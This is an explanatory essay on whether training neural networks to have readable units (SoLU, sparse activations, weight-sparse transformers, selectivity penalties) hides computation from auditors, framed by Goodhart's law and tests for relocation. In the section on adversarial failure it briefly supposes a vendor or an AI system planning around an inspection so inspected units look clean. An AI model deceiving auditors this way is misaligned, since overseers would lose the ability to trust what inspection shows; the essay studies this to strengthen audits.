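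A layer's average score can also improve while its messy units stay the same. Braun and colleagues list two ways to add neurons without changing a ReLU network's output. One is to copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, and the other is to add a neuron with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If 50 of a layer's 100 units are clean, copying each clean unit once raises the clean share from 50% to 67% (100 of 150). Adding 50 clean-looking units with outgoing weights of zero would have the same effect. Training normally can't add units, but it could turn spare ones into copies or into clean-looking units with no outgoing weights, which would raise the score without moving any computation.

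### What hiding a feature costs

Most training also includes some pressure against large weights, often through weight decay, which penalizes the sum of their squares. If a feature passes through one unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, the squares add up to 2. To carry the feature at a tenth of its strength and restore it afterwards, the network would need weights of 0.1 and 10, whose squares add up to 100.01. Weight decay therefore works strongly against encoding a feature faintly in a single unit.

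An L2 penalty on the weights does much less to discourage spreading the feature over 100 units with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.1, because the 200 squared weights again add up to 2. The only added drawback is interference, which may be small when features are sparse.

Random noise in the weights has a related effect. Braun and colleagues proved that, in linear networks, the expected error under such noise grows with the squared size of the hidden activations and of the outgoing weights. This limits how arbitrary the hidden activations can be in networks that withstand the noise. The results were similar in simulations with ReLU networks, where rescaled, duplicated and disconnected neurons all made the network more sensitive to weight noise, though duplicates did less harm because the noise partly averages out across them.

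Performance on new data placed no such limit on the linear networks, which could generalize as well as possible with almost any pattern of hidden activations. An auditor therefore can't conclude from good test results that a clean-looking layer works the way it appears to.

### Selecting among finished networks

Selection changes no weights, so it cannot create a hidden code, but it can favour networks that already have one. Suppose 10 networks out of 100 carry some feature in faint activations, and that this raises their readability scores by one standard deviation on average. If scores are otherwise normally distributed, one of those 10 will have the highest score about 53% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick.

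Repeated selection is more dangerous than selecting once. If a team builds each new batch by slightly altering the previous winners, small steps towards a hidden code can accumulate, much as they do under gradient descent. Candidates may also be less varied than they look. According to a comment on *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, different attempts at building a safe system are likely to succeed or fail together. Similarly, 100 networks with the same architecture and training data might all hide the same feature in the same way, so the team would have no better network to select.

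### Four ways for the score to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise and affects every imperfect measure. The network with the highest readability score probably is clear, but luck probably raised its score too, perhaps because the raters happened to see its tidiest units.

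Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a measure outside the range where it was reliable. In ordinary networks, units whose top nine images are similar might also tend to have fairly uniform weaker responses. A network in which every unit has nine perfectly matched top images may be too unusual for that pattern to hold.

Both kinds of failure can mislead someone who only selects among networks, whereas causal failure requires an intervention. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the measure without any learning. Similarly, filling a layer with clean-looking units that connect to nothing raises a readability score without making the network's computation any more readable. A less obvious case would be a training penalty that tidies the images that most activate each unit and leaves everything else unchanged.

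Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. A vendor who knows which units an auditor will inspect could build a network in which those units look clean. This is feasible, since Geirhos and colleagues showed that people can build networks with misleading visualizations. An AI system that can plan around an inspection would also count as an adversarial agent.

### The best of 100

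Suppose a network's score is $S = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its true clarity and $\xi$ is an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 independent networks has an expected score of $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$.

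For normal variables with mean 0, the expected clarity of a network with a given score is

$$E[G \mid S] = S \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi)} = \frac{S}{2}.$$

The winner's expected true clarity is therefore about 1.8, half its score. Selection still helped, because a random network would have an expected clarity of 0. With 10,000 candidates, the expected score rises to about 5.4 and the expected clarity to 2.7. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure may be the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The correction here is to halve the score, but this requires knowing how large the errors are.

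The calculation is reassuring only because normal errors are seldom extreme. Suppose instead that one network in 1,000 also has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score, such as units that respond only to blank images and so have perfectly matched top examples. With 100 candidates, the pool usually contains no such network, and the winner's expected clarity is about 1.6. With 10,000, about ten networks have the flaw and one of them almost certainly wins. The winner's expected clarity drops to about 1.1, so searching harder produces a worse network. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows more generally that if very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

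### What happened when researchers optimized other proxies

Much of the research on over-optimization concerns reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, whose judgments were too expensive, and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of many answers or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. With both methods, the large model's score for the answers first rose and then fell.

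For selection, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily produce. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and the score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Taking the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. The team fitted the curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then predicted the results for 60,000 in advance.

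If independent normal errors had been the only problem, the large model's score would have kept rising. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so well past the point where it helps.

These results do not support a general rule that selection is safer than training. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further in KL divergence for the same improvement. But at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods looked fairly similar, though reinforcement learning did worse at first and then reached a higher peak. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that choosing from more answers can make it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The case for selecting among networks needs a more specific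 reason, such as that a single round of selection doesn't change any weights.

Better measures help, but slowly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback delays over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. If the reward model has learned from $C$ comparisons and optimization may use a KL divergence of up to $K$, they found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

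$$\sqrt{\min(\log C, K)}.$$

Once $K$ is well above $\log C$, more optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. More comparisons then raise the limit on improvement, but doubling the improvement requires raising their number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and error-free labels, this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best improvement. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\log C$ fitted almost equally well. The experiments used selection and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so they didn't test the formula on a language model trained against the reward model.

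Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy feedback, which is close to the best-of-100 calculation. A readability score learned from human ratings might have a similar limit, though choosing among networks is different from choosing among answers. All this work concerns whether a score stops tracking its target. It doesn't show that computation relocates, because a bad answer can earn a high reward without any computation moving inside the network that wrote it.

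### What would refute relocation

Testing for relocation requires two networks with the same architecture, data and starting weights, one trained with the penalty and one without. They should perform equally well on the tasks the messy units used to support. If the penalized network can no longer recognize cars, it may have lost the car feature rather than moved it.

The tester then replaces each inspected unit's activation with the value implied by its label. A unit labelled "dog" would output 10 for every image with a dog and 0 for every other image. This would delete the car signal from the unit $10a + 0.1b$, and a network that relied on that signal would start to mislabel cars.

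If the tester does this for a whole layer and no skip connection bypasses it, the later layers receive only what the labels convey. If the outputs hardly change, the network isn't using any faint code or unlabelled direction in that layer, at least on the inputs tested, so the tester doesn't need to search the directions one by one. If there are skip connections, the tester also has to ablate what they carry. The test refutes relocation into the skip connections only if this ablation does no more damage in the penalized network than in the other one.

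Failing the replacement test wouldn't prove that computation had moved, since the unpenalized network might fail just as badly. Decoding cars from a layer wouldn't prove it either, because the network may not use that information. If the inspected units and the suspected new location can both recognize cars, ablating only one may do little damage because the other acts as a backup, so the tester should ablate them separately and then together.

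## What happened when language models were built to have readable neurons?

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic changed one component of a language model, hoping that more of its neurons would each respond to a single recognizable thing. People who inspected the neurons found more of them readable, and the models predicted text as well as before. But the researchers also reported signs that the change had made other features harder to see. This is the closest documented case of readable units hiding part of what a network does. The models were trained only to predict text, so the study tests a change in architecture rather than a training penalty.

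### How SoLU favours single neurons

The models were transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It alternates attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with MLP layers, whose neurons process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Neurons in the MLP layers had been especially hard to understand, and the team had made almost no progress on those in the first MLP layer.

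Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. It multiplies each neuron's total by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that total. Elhage and colleagues replaced this number with a softmax, which gives the neurons in a layer shares that add up to 1. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x * \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

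Neurons now compete, because a larger share for one leaves less for the others. If four neurons have totals of (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU turns them into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), nearly removing the small values. SoLU also weakens features that are spread across neurons. The patterns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU shortens the first to 3.8 and the second to 1. This creates an incentive during training to give an important feature its own neuron.

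### What LayerNorm let back in

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Superposition would explain the drop, since a layer can represent fewer features when their directions can't overlap.

The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from each neuron's activation, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. With this change, SoLU models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

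Elhage and colleagues had added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from superposition returning through small activations. Two patterns across four neurons, ignoring the learned scale and shift, illustrate how this could happen:

| Totals | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
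| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1.0, −1.0, 1.0, −1.0) |

The team inspected neurons between the two steps, where the first pattern peaks at 3.8 and the second at 0.37, a tenfold difference. After LayerNorm, the peaks are 1.7 and 1.0, and both patterns have the same length. So a feature spread across neurons 1 and 3 would be too weak to appear among neuron 1's top-activating examples, but the next weights would still receive it at full strength.

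LayerNorm rescales the whole layer together, so it amplifies a faint pattern only when no strong one is present. Suppose the second pattern occurs while neuron 2 has a total of 4, so the totals are (1, 4, 1, 0). The gap between neurons 1 and 4 after LayerNorm then falls from 2.0 to about 0.03. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when those features are absent.

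LayerNorm also cancels the competition between neurons. The softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm removes any common factor, so

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x * e^x).$$

A model that used $x * e^x$, which is SoLU without the division by the sum of $e^x$ across the layer, would make identical predictions, but its neurons would look different at the point of inspection. If neuron 1 has a total of 3 on two inputs, and neuron 2 also has a total of 3 on the second, SoLU gives neuron 1 an activation of 2.6 on the first input and 1.4 on the second. Without the division, neuron 1's activation would be about 60 on both. The division therefore ranks inputs higher among a neuron's top examples when that neuron is active alone. Some of the neurons' clean appearance may come from this step, which doesn't affect the model's predictions.

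### The blinded ratings

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one to two minutes reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the activations highlighted. A neuron counted as readable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

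In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the readable share rose from about 35% to 60%. If the 240 neurons of each kind are independent random samples, that gap is more than five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, or roughly one standard error. The largest model may therefore not have benefited at all, but the sample is also too small to establish that the benefit shrinks with size. The team suggested that large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

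SoLU accounted for only part of the gain. When the team trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models.

One of the three raters found a larger gap than the others, about 20% against 60%. This rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. SoLU shrinks those activations before anyone inspects them, so such a rater would see a larger improvement whether or not later layers still used them.

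### The "left/right" neuron

To look for hidden features, the team collected examples from across each neuron's whole range of activations, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed readable, many more examples didn't fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before it, especially among the weaker activations.

One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand of its examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The sorting was informal and unblinded, so his expectations may have influenced it, but the team thought the effect was so striking that it had to be real.

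Later layers receive the activations after LayerNorm, so the label "left/right" only partly describes what this neuron passes on. The sorting doesn't show that the model uses the unrelated activity, because LayerNorm changes small values even when they carry nothing useful. In the first row of the table, for example, it turned the three zeros into −0.6. A direct test would remove the weak activations after LayerNorm and measure how much worse the predictions get. The drop in performance without LayerNorm is indirect evidence that they would get worse, though LayerNorm could have restored part of that performance by making training easier.

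It is also uncertain whether SoLU moved any features. The ordinary models probably already had many features spread across neurons, and SoLU may have left some of those in place but weakened them. An auditor who reads only top examples would see much the same result either way.

After publication, the team added a warning about its own measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when models are optimized for clean strong activations. They now considered top examples "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" intended to produce neurons with one meaning each. This is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, because the team had raised the readability score and then no longer trusted it as a guide to what they wanted.

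The researchers still considered SoLU a net gain because it helped them understand many features they had been unable to find before. In the early layers of larger models, for example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that was active on base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Neurons in such a small model affect the output almost directly, so the researchers could see this neuron's effect in its weights. It made mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. The base64 label therefore described the neuron's effect on the output as well as the text that activated it most.

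That argument is convincing for research, where anyone can study the readable neurons first and leave the rest for later, but an auditor can't leave the rest for later. Elhage and colleagues themselves warned that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could easily get a false sense of understanding all the features.

### Why a lone active neuron can still have two meanings

A researcher who cared only about understanding could drop LayerNorm and accept worse predictions. Anthropic's team pursued this approach for some time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes several attempts to make activations sparse during training, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, because directions can't overlap when no two neurons are ever active together, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

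They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard measure for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The neuron could respond to A alone or to both A and B:

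| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's token for certain | B, C or D, one third each | $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, one half each | C or D, one half each | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower when the neuron has two meanings than when it has one, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even though superposition is impossible. With squared error, the loss is the same in both cases.

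The neuron in this example is equally active for A and B, so its top examples would show both, and a rater would mark it as unreadable. The example also depends on having too few neurons. With four neurons, one active at a time, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that no architectural change would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. This is plausible if text contains far more useful features than a layer has neurons.

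"Towards Monosemanticity" instead used dictionary learning, which looks for features as directions in a trained model's activations. It used sparse autoencoders to extract between 512 and 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoders are trained to minimize squared error, and by that measure a unit with one meaning can do as well as a unit with two. The language model doesn't change during this process, so it isn't trained to look readable.

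### Wider layers and harder limits

More recent work suggests that sparse activations can produce readable neurons if the layer is wide enough. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to exactly zero. SoLU only shrinks the weaker activations, so LayerNorm can enlarge them again, but rescaling can't enlarge a zero. Some of the eight remaining activations may still be weak.

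The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe each of 100 random neurons from the examples that activated it most. Using only that description, the language model then sorted 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, against 61% for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%, so width alone explains little of the gain. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the equally accurate ordinary model, which had 1,024.

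This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings because the descriptions had to predict new examples. But the active passages in the test came disproportionately from strong activations, so a second meaning at weak activations might have lowered a neuron's score only slightly. Korznikov and colleagues also used ablation. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they silenced every MLP neuron except 11, and the model still gave "eat" 95% of its original probability. Silencing only those 11 reduced it to 20% of the original. In 14 of 15 further examples, keeping 50 neurons or fewer was enough to reach 95%.

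Penalties seem to work less well. *Training for Interpretability*, an essay on experiments with a language model of about 30 million parameters, compares two penalties with a limit on active neurons. A penalty on correlations between neurons reduced those correlations by around 40%, but polysemanticity, measured by how evenly a neuron's activity was spread over different kinds of context, rose by about 15%. The neurons became harder to read without any sign that computation had moved. This can happen because two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each responds to an arbitrary mixture of things.

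The other penalty targeted polysemanticity directly and lowered it by about 20% at its weakest setting. When the penalty was 100 times stronger, the model's predictions became much worse and polysemanticity rose. Limiting each layer to 10% of its neurons lowered polysemanticity by about 30%, with only slightly worse predictions. In the essay, 20 neurons from each model were also inspected using their top ten examples. Nine were clear in the model with the limit, seven in the model with the direct penalty and five in the ordinary model, but these samples are too small to show that the methods differ. Sparse autoencoders needed fewer features to describe the limited model's activations but reproduced them less accurately, so some features may have remained entangled in ways the polysemanticity score didn't detect.

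### Removing almost all the connections

A limit on activations still allows dense connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models and tightened the limit during training until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but less strictly, keeping one in four.

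Weight decay lets a network spread a feature over many units, but a limit on nonzero weights discourages this, because using 100 units takes 100 times as many nonzero weights as using one. The limit also discourages changing a layer's axes, because mixing units usually turns zeros into nonzero weights. It applies throughout the network, including the connections to and from the residual stream, so training can't move the computation to an unconstrained layer. The only dense part is a table that adjusts each prediction according to the most recent token, and this table is easy to interpret.

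A single unit can still carry faint signals, since a weight of 10 counts the same as a weight of 0.1. Some of the models' units do carry information in how strongly they activate. For example, one channel's activation level encodes how deeply a list is nested, so its top examples would show only the deepest lists.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it well while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the team instead removed only a circuit's nodes from the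 full model, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit. The other 32 are unexplained, but they are few enough for someone to examine.

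The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. They had found that one model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Such predictions test understanding more directly than a small circuit or a clean set of top examples does.

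Sparsity doesn't remove every mixed unit. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over a few nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips handle scattered zeros badly. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still described preserving readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult.

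### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Circuit size is a readability score, and the algorithm that searches for small circuits can exploit it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this by training similar models on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and some of them did on the third. The circuits also looked readable.

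Drori then used the algorithm to look for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed around 10. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the algorithm still produced a compact circuit for a task there was no reason to expect the model to perform.

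Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In the examples used to find the circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, one full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of its circuits gave it a probability of almost zero, which means they relied on the shortcut and the full model didn't. In other circuits, individual nodes had a different meaning than in the full model.

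Normalization contributed here too. Removing nodes reduces the total activation reaching the final LayerNorm, which then amplifies whatever is left. A few nodes that barely influenced the original model can therefore determine the circuit's answer. When Drori held the amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger. LayerNorm, which could hide features from an inspector in the SoLU models, made an explanation look more complete than it was in this case.

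Drori blames the search algorithm and says that little can be learned from the results about weight-sparse training itself. The results also don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which a supposedly irrelevant node must be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text. A comment on Drori's post recommends removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, which would make it harder for a circuit to succeed because errors cancel out.

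Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks. They removed one weight at a time from a model and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then only where it applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and no more than 25% in the second, averaged over text not used to write the rule.

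Among nonzero weights, 15% passed reliably in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model of the same architecture and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Because the test relies on interventions and covers ordinary text, this is good evidence that sparse training changes more than the appearance of a few top examples. But even in OpenAI's model, about 85% of the nonzero weights lacked a reliable short description. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules couldn't express, since the rules used only nearby tokens.

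The results also show how much a neuron's label can leave out. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect digits, but several of its nine incoming weights matter for numbers of different lengths. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to increase the share of weights that pass. Their measure would then be under the same pressure as the SoLU ratings were, and a model might satisfy it with weights that each follow simple rules but combine in ways the rules don't describe.

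Specially designed models may also be less necessary than the early work implied. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that computation in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. The few neurons in such a description aren't necessarily readable, but they give researchers somewhere to start without retraining the model.

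### Guessing the right concepts

Another objection to these projects, unrelated to optimizing a score, is that their designers have to decide in advance what form a network's concepts will take, for example that few should be active at once or that each should have few connections. The world, and a network that has learned from it, may be structured differently. Sparsity is a reasonable general guess, but it doesn't settle which activations should be sparse, how sparse they should be, or how to enforce it. On this view, designers need to discover a network's concepts by studying it, and any detail they choose without such evidence is likely to be wrong.

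Random forests are a useful precedent. A single decision tree is easy to follow, but practical systems combined many trees and became about as hard to interpret as a neural network. When designers guess wrong about which concepts a model should use, they get a model that is hard to interpret or performs poorly. They can see that something was wrong, but not which concepts would have been right.

If designers have guessed the wrong concepts, the failure should be visible, because units will stay mixed or performance will fall. SoLU without LayerNorm and the models with one active neuron fit this description. Under Goodhart's law, by contrast, the units look clean and performance holds up, but the score stops reflecting what the network does. SoLU with LayerNorm is closer to that. A sudden gain in readability with no loss of performance is therefore a reason to look for a way around the constraint,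 such as LayerNorm, though a correct guess about concepts could produce the same result because it would also make learning easier.

Defenders of sparsity reply that a guess can be useful without being exactly right. Sparse autoencoders make only the crude assumption that few features are active at once. They could easily have returned arbitrary sparse patterns, but their features usually seem closer to recognizable concepts than neurons do. Requiring sparse connections as well lets researchers describe some behaviours with a few parts, where they previously needed many interconnected features. If each added constraint brings the units closer to the network's real concepts, researchers can keep adding constraints and checking the results.

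The approach could be useful even if commercial models are never specially built this way. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the researchers behind the OpenAI work, describes the need to train new models as a drawback that the team accepts because it makes the circuits clean. Gao and colleagues also experimented with linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the dense model. Switching the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

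The strength of the reply depends on how researchers check each step. If they judge a new constraint by whether the units look cleaner, they are again optimizing a readability score. The bracket experiment is a better example to follow, because the circuit implied a specific mistake that the researchers could then look for in the full network.

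## What happened when image classifiers were trained for selective units?

SoLU favours readable neurons through the architecture of a layer. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead added a score for single units, class selectivity, directly to the training loss of image classifiers. The score is high when a unit responds much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Training could lower it a long way with little loss of accuracy, but raising it made every network worse. They also checked whether the signals measured by the score had moved elsewhere, but only in networks trained to be less selective, whereas a developer who wants readable units would train for more selectivity.

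### Deleting selective units

The experiment followed a dispute over whether selective units matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, then deleted units one at a time by setting their activations to zero. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

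However, accuracy averaged over all classes can hide large drops in individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, which by itself lowers the average over 365 classes by only about 0.14 points.

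In this study too, selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's overall importance, but it predicted well how much deleting the unit would hurt the worst-affected class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's axes at random and deleted random directions. This hurt individual classes less than deleting units did, so the units were specialized.

Deletion experiments have two further weaknesses. If several units carry the same information, removing one has little effect. Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it tests a network that has already been trained with them.

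### A loss with a single knob

Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the whole map and over all images of a class. They then compared the class with the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

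A unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity index of 0, and one that responds to a single class has an index of 1. If a unit responds twice as strongly to its favourite class as to the others, its index is about 0.33. The training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha \, \overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the mean index within each layer, averaged across layers. It leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective. The single knob is $\alpha$: positive values reward selectivity and negative values penalize it.

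The researchers trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. They ran each setting of $\alpha$ 20 times with different random seeds.

In ResNet18, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. ResNet20's accuracy did not improve with lower selectivity, but it fell only about two points when mean selectivity was close to zero. VGG16 lost about one point when its selectivity fell to a tenth of the usual level.

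Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, including the weakest, $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 5$, accuracy was about 25%. The other two networks also lost accuracy, and ResNet20 lost it even faster than ResNet18.

In a post about this work, Meta AI (2020) argued that if a network without cat neurons can recognize cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because an ordinary network may still rely on its cat units, as the place-recognition network relied on its bed unit, even if a differently trained network can recognize cats without them.

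Class selectivity also differs from visual clarity. If a unit detects only fur, and fur is equally common in 100 of 200 classes and absent from the rest, its selectivity index would be about 0.34. That is close to the average in the unmodified ResNet18, even though the unit would be easy to interpret. Penalizing selectivity could therefore remove clear units, and rewarding it could discourage useful features that many classes share.

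### Did selectivity move to other directions?

A network could satisfy a penalty on selective units by rotating its selective signals into directions that span many units. A ReLU makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for it in two ways.

The first check used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted combinations of units in one network that correlate best with combinations in another. The resulting distance between two layers is zero if one layer's activations are a rotation of the other's. Networks that start from different random seeds always differ, so as a baseline, Leavitt and Morcos measured the 190 distances between pairs of the 20 networks trained at each penalty strength. They compared these with the 400 distances between those networks and ordinary ones.

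Penalized networks were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet18, and the gap grew as the penalty increased. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should have been similar.

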